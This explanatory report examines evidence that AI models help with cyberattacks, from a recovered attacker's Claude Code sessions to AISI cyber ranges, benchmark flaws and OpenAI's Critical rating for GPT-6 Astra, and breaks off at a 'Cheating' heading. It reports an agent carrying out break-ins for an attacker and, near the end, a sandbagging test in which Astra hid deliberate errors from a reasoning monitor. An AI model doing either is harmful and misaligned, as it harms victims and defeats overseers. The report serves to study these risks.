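# AI Help with Cyberattacks: The Evidence, and How Refusal Policies Compare with Real Misuse

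## What counts as AI help with a cyberattack

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, spy on, steal from or damage computer systems without their owners' permission. Specialists also call it an offensive cyber operation. Criminals attack for money, governments for espionage or sabotage, and some activists for a political cause. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and analyse computer code, and attackers now use them for both. The companies that make the models forbid their use in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section, in force since 15 September 2025, listing prohibited ways of compromising computers, networks and infrastructure.

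Attackers still break these rules with the companies' own products. In June 2026 OALABS, a security research group, described more than 1,000 sessions in which one attacker had worked with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two tools that let a model run commands on a computer. The attacker had copied both tools onto someone else's server, and the owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to the researchers. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often typed only vague instructions. Claude then looked up the services each target exposed to the internet, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the access worked and collected data. The sessions document break-ins at 14 or more companies.

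The logs show that a model did much of the technical work in the 14 break-ins, but they don't prove that AI caused them, because the same person might have broken into the same companies with older tools, more slowly or with someone else's help. The logs also don't confirm that the attacker earned anything from the stolen data. How much AI helped depends on which part of the attack one looks at and what one compares it with.

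### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages, because an attacker who fails at one stage usually cannot go on to the next. The defence company Lockheed Martin divides the chain into seven stages, while MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a much more detailed catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. Five stages are enough to follow the evidence on AI: finding targets, getting in, moving through the network, taking data and making money. Some attacks skip stages, since a spy doesn't need to make money from the attack and a saboteur may destroy data without taking any.

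Finding targets, or reconnaissance, is mostly reading. The attacker collects the names and email addresses of an organisation's staff and finds out which programs and versions its computers expose to the internet. A model can summarise public pages, pick out the useful names and explain published security notices. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from a catalogue by Google's threat analysts of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The uses it lists at this stage include research on publicly reported flaws and on a target's infrastructure.

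Two common ways to break into computer systems are stealing a legitimate user's login details and exploiting a flaw in software, according to *Hacking with AI* (2024) from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Attackers often steal login details by phishing, which means sending a deceptive message that persuades someone to hand them over. A model can help with phishing by writing fluent text in any language or by imitating a familiar voice or face.

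The other way in is through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Many organisations are slow to install fixes for known flaws, and an attacker can target them by working from a published description of the flaw and adapting an exploit that others have released. Finding a zero-day, by contrast, can take an expert months. A model that searches code for unknown flaws therefore gives a different kind of help from one that tidies up an existing exploit, although a headline may describe both as "AI hacking".

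The first machine an attacker breaks into rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker usually has to gain wider permissions and reach other computers on the network. This often involves malware, which is software written to damage a system, disrupt it or give someone unauthorised access to it. The attacker also has to keep a channel open for sending commands. A model can write the malware, explain an unfamiliar system or work out why a command has failed. The attacker tries to stay hidden from security software throughout, and DFRLab treats this evasion as a separate activity. Disguising malicious code is a programming task, so a model may be able to help with that too.

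Taking data involves a search, since a company may hold millions of files, few of them worth stealing. Rodriguez and colleagues list identifying sensitive documents in large data stores among the uses of AI that Google's analysts had observed. The last stage is making money. The attacker may threaten to publish the data, sell it, commit fraud with it, or use ransomware to lock the victim's files and demand payment. In the sessions that OALABS recovered, Claude drafted a report on each successful break-in, estimating in dollars how much money the data might bring in, and the attacker eventually obtained a list of ways to profit from it. This is help at the final stage, though nobody knows whether it led to any income.

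The same amount of help matters more at some stages of an attack than at others. Rodriguez and colleagues use the word bottleneck for a stage that seriously hinders the attacker because of the time, knowledge or effort it demands. For a group that already writes convincing phishing messages but has never been able to find a zero-day, a model that writes the messages saves some labour, while a model that finds a zero-day opens up targets the group could not reach before. Even a long list of the stages at which an attacker consulted a chatbot may not show whether any of them was a bottleneck.

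### From answering questions to taking actions

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Some researchers call this a scaffold. A model that uses a harness to take many steps towards a goal is an agent, and Claude Code and Codex are examples. An attacker who "used AI" may have asked a chatbot to explain an error message and still carried out the attack themselves, or may have given an agent a target and left it to do most of the work and make many of the decisions. Most uses fall somewhere between the two.

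The harness also affects how well the model performs. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found that on software engineering tasks, agents with the best harnesses built by outside developers reliably did better than the same kinds of model with minimal harnesses. Test results therefore apply to a model in a particular harness, and an attacker may have a better or worse harness than the tester.

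Where the model runs also matters. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so developers can refuse requests, keep records of them and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and run the model elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, where no developer can monitor them. Developers can enforce a usage policy only while they control access to the model.

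None of the technical activities described so far is criminal in itself. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These specialists search for flaws and write exploits as attackers do, but they have permission. DFRLab remarks that what a hacker wants from a model, such as a script or an email, closely resembles what people want from it for harmless purposes. So whether an answer counts as help with an attack often depends on a fact about the user that does not appear in the request.

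### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of AI and cyberattacks run together four claims, each of which needs its own proof:

- Capability: a model can do the task.
- Uplift: the model makes a person better at the task.
- Use: somebody used the model in an attack.
- Dependence: the attack would have failed without the model.

A capability claim describes what a model can do under stated conditions, such as turning the description of a flaw into a working exploit on a practice system. It does not involve an attacker. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they achieve without it. Even a model with impressive capabilities may provide little or no uplift. An expert may save only an hour, while a beginner may not know what to ask for or may not notice that the answer is wrong. A model too weak to carry out an attack on its own can still provide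 uplift, for instance by explaining the one error that has kept a learner stuck for a week.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish better skills, which let more people launch sophisticated attacks, from greater throughput, which means more attacks in less time. DFRLab asks who benefits. If models turn beginners into passable hackers, ordinary crime will probably increase, which hurts organisations with weak defences. If they mainly strengthen skilled groups, including those that work for governments, the danger is to well-protected systems. A single figure for "AI uplift" would not distinguish between these two problems, which call for different policies.

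Whether an attacker used AI is a question of historical fact, and the sessions that OALABS recovered prove beyond reasonable doubt that one did. But an attacker can use a model without gaining much from it, for example by having it write a program that was already free to download. A count of attacks "involving AI" is therefore a poor measure of harm. It will rise as attackers adopt AI for the same everyday chores as other people who work with computers, whether or not their attacks get worse.

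Dependence is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the model. A claim of dependence is also unclear unless it names the alternative, which might be a search engine, a ready-made hacking tool, another company's model or a paid accomplice. Bengio and colleagues define a model's marginal risk as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. An attack can therefore depend on AI in general without depending on any one company's product. A government asking whether AI has made the world more dangerous should compare the attack with what would have happened without any AI, while a developer deciding what its model should refuse should compare it with what the attacker would have done using the next available option.

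In the case of the 14 companies, the OALABS researchers judged that the agent had supplied much of the structure and technical execution that the attacker "appeared to lack". This is a reasonable reading, and it suggests that the attacker depended on the agent. The attacker also made elementary mistakes, such as asking Claude to edit a résumé that contained their full name, which support the researchers' view but don't prove it. Because the attacker delegated the work, it is unclear what they could have done alone, and their short instructions may have come from laziness rather than ignorance.

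AI's role is harder to establish when the claim is about cyberattacks in general. A rise in reported attacks might come from AI, but Bengio and colleagues note that it could also come from better detection.

### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and each is good for some of them and nearly useless for others.

Capability tests measure how well a model answers questions, solves puzzles or attacks a simulated network. They cannot show that an attacker would get the same result against a real company, or would try. Bengio and colleagues note that most tests cover isolated skills, and that success at analysing a program's source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. The UK AI Security Institute similarly cautions that its own results do not capture everything that determines real-world impact.

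Trials with people measure uplift directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the research organisation RAND ran for the institute. Its 157 participants worked on the same kinds of security challenge, and half of them, chosen at random, had AI tools. The random assignment lets the researchers attribute a clear difference between the groups to the AI rather than to talent. Such a trial cannot reproduce a criminal with a motive, months of time and a free choice of victims. It also takes so long to run that newer models may be available by the time the results appear.

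Company reports come from developers who look for misuse on their own services and from security firms that track attackers on behalf of customers. Developers can see the requests people make, so their reports are strong evidence that misuse happens. But developers choose which cases to publish and see little of what the same people do elsewhere, so the reports are weak evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical misuse.

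Forensic evidence consists of the traces an attack leaves behind, such as malware on a victim's machine or scripts on a server the attacker rented. It can show what the attacker did and occasionally that a model was involved, for example when the malware contacts an AI service while it runs. It rarely shows how much of the work the model did, because finished code does not record whether a person or a model wrote it.

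Recovered logs fill that gap. They contain the attacker's requests and the model's replies in order, including the requests that the model declined. But researchers obtain them only when an attacker makes a mistake. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a second collection, which Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, assembled from files that hackers accidentally exposed online. Such a collection is bound to underrepresent careful attackers, who may well be the more skilled ones. Logs also may not show whether an attacker used what the model produced. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes an operator whose AI agent wrote a series of campaign emails. The researchers could confirm from the logs that the agent wrote the emails, but not that anyone sent them.

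## Testing what a model can do without human help

Researchers can run a capability test whenever a new model appears, sometimes before its release, without waiting for an attacker to leave logs on an open server. They give the model a target and a goal, let it work alone, and record whether it reaches the goal. The score also depends on decisions the testers make beforehand, which can turn a failure into a success. They pick the tasks, find out how long people take to do them, choose a harness and a compute limit, decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on, set the number of attempts, and define success.

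### Choosing the tasks

Most tests use capture-the-flag challenges, exploit benchmarks or cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag challenge is a small program or website with a deliberate flaw and a hidden string of characters, the flag, that the solver can read only by breaking the security. A computer can check the answer instantly, so testers can run many attempts. But the solver knows that a flaw exists and can be exploited, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a program with no usable flaw.

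The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. In early 2024, models succeeded just over 10% of the time on its apprentice tasks, which suit people with less than a year in the field. By late 2025, they succeeded half the time, and one model had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged a success rate of 71.4% on AISI's hardest capture-the-flag set, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, according to Digital Today. The earlier GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, according to gentic.news.

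In an exploit benchmark, testers usually give the model a reported flaw in real software and check whether it can produce a working exploit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such benchmark, ExploitBench. Because the flaws were public, the answers might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra took control of the software far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) during the test.

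Some testers no longer supply a flaw for the model to exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of tasks that the security company built from current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model receives only an objective that the testers can verify, with no planted weakness or marked route. Success is stronger evidence than a captured flag because the model has beaten a product that people use. Failure is harder to interpret because the task may have been impossible.

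A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to complete a whole chain of steps, so errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot retry would finish a 32-step chain in about 19% of runs (0.95^32). At 98% per step, it would finish in about 52%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap on a range. Real agents do retry, which reduces this effect, but a model that seldom recovers from its mistakes will still do much worse on a range than its scores on separate puzzles would suggest.

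### Timing human experts

Testers measure how hard a task is by how long it takes people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a "narrow" suite of self-contained problems in skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does by taking it apart). AISI timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If the estimates are too long, models look more capable than they are. The evidence is weakest for the hardest tasks, because the suite has only six that take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed attempting them.

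How long a task takes a person is also an inconsistent guide to how hard it is for a model. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI thought an expert could spend about 12 hours on it. AISI has also seen models struggle with tasks that people do quickly.

### Setting the harness and the budget

A limit on tokens, the short pieces of words that models read and write, limits how long a model can keep working. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrow suite and up to 100 million on its ranges. It keeps the smaller limit low so that results stay comparable over time and the newest models don't solve every task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond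 100 million tokens. Real attackers can use as many tokens as they can afford, so a capped score understates what a patient, well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

The harness can matter as much as the budget. The American consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. An inexpensive harness then closed the gap between the models (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*), so the ranking is a poor basis for deciding which models are dangerous. In the UK AI Security Institute's software engineering tests, the best outside harness raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. The difference has since shrunk, perhaps because newer models need less support or because nobody has yet built the best harness for them.

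### Switching off safeguards, repeating and scoring

Testers often work with a version of the model whose safeguards the developer has switched off. Otherwise, a refusal would count as a failure, and the score would mix what the model can do with what its developer lets it do. Testing without safeguards is the right way to judge what could happen if they failed or somebody stole the model, but the results don't describe what an ordinary customer gets. The exploit results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra don't either, because they reflect the looser access the company offers for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

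A model may take a different path each time it attempts a task, so one attempt is weak evidence of its ability. AISI normally makes ten. Testers can report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of tasks the model solves at least once, and the two can differ greatly. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten long attack scenarios and solved nine of the ten at least once. The share solved at least once is relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly without consequence. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If the target company notices the first failed attempt and fixes the weakness, the chance might stay near 30%.

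Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A standard statistical calculation shows that 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to about 65%. Small differences between models on a range are therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless other results support them.

Scoring can be all or nothing, or it can give credit for partial progress. A model that stalls after 25 of 32 steps fails under all-or-nothing scoring, though a human could perhaps finish the job from there. AISI publishes both the number of complete successes and the average number of steps completed for a given number of tokens. The step counts can give early warning because they rise before any model completes every step.

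### The time horizon

A success rate depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in the test, so it is a poor way to track progress over years. AISI instead uses the time horizon, a method that the non-profit METR developed for software tasks. Testers run a model on tasks of many lengths, relate its success rate to the time an expert would need, and estimate the task length at which it would succeed at a given rate, such as 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, AISI put this length at 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes is the expert's time, and the model might need much less. The model would also solve some longer tasks, but less reliably.

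To estimate the pace of progress, AISI takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons, which amounts to assuming that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which implies about 2.8-fold growth in a year (2^1.5). In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, which implies about 5.9-fold growth (2^2.55). Over two years, the slower rate gives 8-fold growth and the faster one about 34-fold. A government that had planned its defences around the November estimate would have had to revise the plan three months later.

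The two estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, and each could be right for its own period. The 8-month figure in the UK AI Security Institute's trends report covers progress since early 2023. The institute called it an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

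The February estimate is based on few models, but it does not depend heavily on any one of them. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of about 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold a year. METR's results on different tasks, in software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. An increase from 16 minutes to 8 hours is 30-fold, or about 4.9 doublings, which would take 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview appeared about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, and in AISI's tests it completed all six tasks longer than eight hours, on every attempt and within the token limit. AISI could not say whether the two models marked a single jump or a faster trend. It also could not determine how long their horizons were, because they may exceed its longest task, which takes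 an expert 12 hours.

The time horizon shows that models were completing longer and longer tasks of this kind, with each doubling taking months rather than years. But a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any 12 hours of work an attacker needs done, because AISI's narrow tasks are self-contained, unlike an attack on a company.

### The first two ranges

AISI therefore also tests models on ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery. Nobody defends either network, and the model starts with access that an attacker would first have to gain. The results therefore show what a model can do after a break-in, but provide little evidence of whether it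 could break in.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the version AISI tested then succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 by AISI's count, though some news reports give 2. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

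With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower and the new version's stronger results in AISI's other tests make a real improvement more likely. The new version was an update to the same model and kept its name, so test results can go out of date even when no new product is released.

### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

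Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) emphasises that Zero Energy has no intentional route to compromise, so in this respect it resembles a real network more than a puzzle. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separately administered sections, for corporate, management and research use. Their protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and malware detection software on the machines. The model started on a computer that could reach the network, but it had no login details. It had to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems without instructions on how to do so.

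AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The differences in results are far too large for luck to explain. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3% of the time.

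| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

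GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Few criminals would find these sums an obstacle. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

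AISI listed many limits on the result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup mistake also gave the models a better start than AISI intended. According to Zorz, a router configuration error let them pass off their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about whether models can break into a network, which AISI had meant it to test. The error matters less for comparing models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

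The range also differed from a real company's network. AISI had turned off a family of Windows protections that guards stored login details, among other things, because it worked poorly on simulated machines, and the software lacked fixes released from September 2026 onwards. Both made the attack easier. The network had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on, and no forgotten old systems or staff to deceive. Their absence may have made the attack harder. AISI also thought that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, so 15 hours and $168 are not the minimum for such an attack.

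### The missing defender

The most important difference from a real attack is that no person or AI system was there to respond to an intrusion. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team. An agent that spends 15 hours testing hypotheses makes many failed attempts, which leave traces. At a company with a staffed monitoring team, somebody might notice these and disconnect the first affected machine within the hour. A model that succeeds in every run on a network without such a team might then succeed in few or none.

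How much this objection weakens the result depends on how well the models can evade detection, which Irregular tested separately. In a set of 22 short challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate in evasion was 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. The set is small, and Irregular did not test evasion against people. Still, these results suggest that evasion, which a model would need on a monitored network, hardly improved while the other skills did. The large gap between the two models on Zero Energy could therefore be narrower on a range with active defenders.

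The objection has less force where the victims have no such team. In the case OALABS documented, a careless attacker with an older generation of tools broke into at least 14 companies, despite whatever monitoring they had. Speed also matters, because a five-hour run can begin in the evening and end before anyone arrives at work. The NCSC knew that the range had no defenders and still told organisations to reassess their resilience. Since most networks are not among the best defended, that advice is sensible even if Zero Energy exaggerates the danger to those that are.

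Before publishing the Zero Energy results, AISI announced that it would add active defences to its tests. Until it or someone else reports results from tests with those defences, the public evidence does not establish how often these models would succeed against a defended company.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is a "Critical" model

OpenAI classifies its models' cyber abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and it placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for the model Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human involvement, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general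 goal. A hardened system is one configured to resist attack.

Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict the rating. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found zero-days in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, Elite, and Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

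The two companies' browser tests show how verdicts can differ so much. In Irregular's test, the model ran its own code inside the browser, but the testers had disabled the sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. An attacker would normally need a further exploit to escape it. In expert-led assessments for OpenAI, the model escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control.

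If both accounts are accurate, GPT-6 Astra can defeat at least some hardened targets, and Irregular's conclusion applies to the targets and conditions of its own test. The experts may account for part of the difference. The threshold excludes human intervention, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how much they contributed, for example by choosing promising components or redirecting the model when it got stuck. The announcement also describes success against only one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems. The published evidence for the rating on finding and exploiting zero-days is therefore suggestive but incomplete, and Irregular's result is a reason for doubt.

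Irregular's difficulty labels also need some caution because they are predictions. If they matched the difficulty that models actually face, success rates should fall from each group to the next. But GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. A model that solves no Elite challenges may be far from solving them or only just short of it.

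AISI's Zero Energy range required a model to carry out a complete attack on a hardened network from a single objective, which corresponds closely to the threshold's other condition. AISI found that the results support OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are Critical. This finding came three months after OpenAI first applied the rating to Astra. AISI is a government body and designed the range itself, so its finding is a real check on the company's judgement. However, the finding is limited by the range's weaknesses, above all the missing defenders and the setup error, and it comes from a single simulated network.

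Irregular's finding and the Critical rating can both be correct, because a model needs to meet only one condition for that rating. GPT-6 Astra can get through a well-configured, unmonitored network on its own, and it can find new flaws in widely used products. Irregular did not see it beat the most heavily protected individual products, and OpenAI's evidence that it can do so depends on tests in which experts took part. The remaining disagreement is about the word "hardened", which OpenAI, AISI and Irregular each apply to different targets. To settle it, they would have to run the same model on the same targets with the same budget, and report exactly what help it had.

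## How capability tests can mislead or fail

A capability score that is too high may lead a developer to withhold a model that defenders could safely have used, while one that is too low may lead it to release a model with safeguards that are too weak. The same test can contain both errors if the model has memorised the answers to some tasks, which raises its score, and other tasks have no answer, which lowers it.

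### Memorised and exhausted tests

GPT-6 Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench probably overstates its skill. The benchmark contains 41 published flaws in Chrome's V8 component. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and makes five attempts. An automatic grader looks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to making the program run code of the attacker's choice. The model earns full marks for a flaw if it gets such code to run in any attempt. Otherwise it gets credit for the share of the 16 signs it showed across all five.

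Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, which suggests that the test had become too easy or too familiar. Stronger evidence comes from one transcript, in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw in the task, recalled a different published flaw, and took control of the program through that one. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can develop an exploit for the flaw it is given. OpenAI believes that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score.

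The company's rebuilt version of the test should avoid this, because its 20 flaws all became public after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives these results:

| | ExploitBench | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41, older | 20, from June to August 2026 |
| What the score measures | Progress, including partial progress | How often the model ran its own code |
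| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) |

noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the launch figures, treats the fall from 100% to 39% as a measure of how much of the perfect score was due to the test rather than the model. The two figures are too different for that. The new one apparently gives no credit for partial progress. It can't be the share of flaws that Astra beat at least once either, because 39% of 20 is 7.8. OpenAI adds that some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all, so 100% may be impossible. The new flaws could also simply be harder. The drop is a good reason to distrust the old score, but it doesn't reveal how much memorisation contributed.

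Astra scored 1.3 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, the older test, and 3.4 times as high on the new one, using the 11.5% figure. When models already score close to the maximum, a test can't show much difference between them. ExploitBench therefore understated Astra's lead, as well as overstating what it could do with an unfamiliar flaw. OpenAI has retired two older cyber tests because its models had reached the top of their scoring range.

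Keeping a test private prevents memorisation, but the test can still become too easy. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering with 262 compiled programs derived from 19 privately developed ones. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

### Impossible tasks and setup errors

Impossible tasks lower scores. ExploitGym, another benchmark of known flaws, requires the model to capture a flag by exploiting one particular flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. The creators could not easily remove these tasks because telling whether a flaw is exploitable can be difficult research in itself. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. If the estimate holds for the version OpenAI used, Astra solved 61%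 to 71% of the solvable tasks.

When every model fails a task, an evaluator can suspect that the task is impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models before July 2026. Some of these tasks may have been solvable but too hard for those models.

Setup errors can raise scores, as the router mistake on Zero Energy probably did. OpenAI caught such an error in the browser test that supports Astra's Critical rating. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit that escaped the sandbox, but experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the released version's protections, which made it easier to exploit. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

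The system card also explains how much the experts contributed, which OpenAI's earlier announcement left unclear. OpenAI let them supervise the model for safety and check its results, but not offer ideas or steer its research. This strengthens the case for the rating.

### Scores that are too low

Limits on a test can distort comparisons between models as well as the scores themselves. The rebuilt ExploitBench stopped each run after 300 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 5.5%, compared with 11.5% when the model hit fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times the lower figure but 3.4 times the higher one, so under-measuring Sol, its predecessor, exaggerates progress. Developers also set different limits on the same benchmark. noze points out that OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai followed such different procedures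 on ExploitGym that their results are not comparable.

The harness can make an even larger difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test unrelated to security, the organisation that runs the test measured 63% for Astra with one harness and 99% with another. An evaluator can check for this problem by rerunning the test with a larger budget or a different harness. If the score rises, the earlier result understated what the model can do.

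Refusals create a different problem, because a model that declines a question may know the answer. The clearest published example comes from biology. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about making biological weapons, Astra scored 63.3%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90.0%. That means Astra gave 38 correct answers and withheld 16. Leaving out the withheld answers, as the non-profit SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 38 of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80%, so Astra falls below it only if withheld answers count as wrong.

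In cyber tests, developers usually avoid this by switching safeguards off or testing a less restricted model. For example, the ExploitGym score that OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 comes from Claude Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did, so a surprisingly low score is less reassuring than it used to be.

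### Cheating

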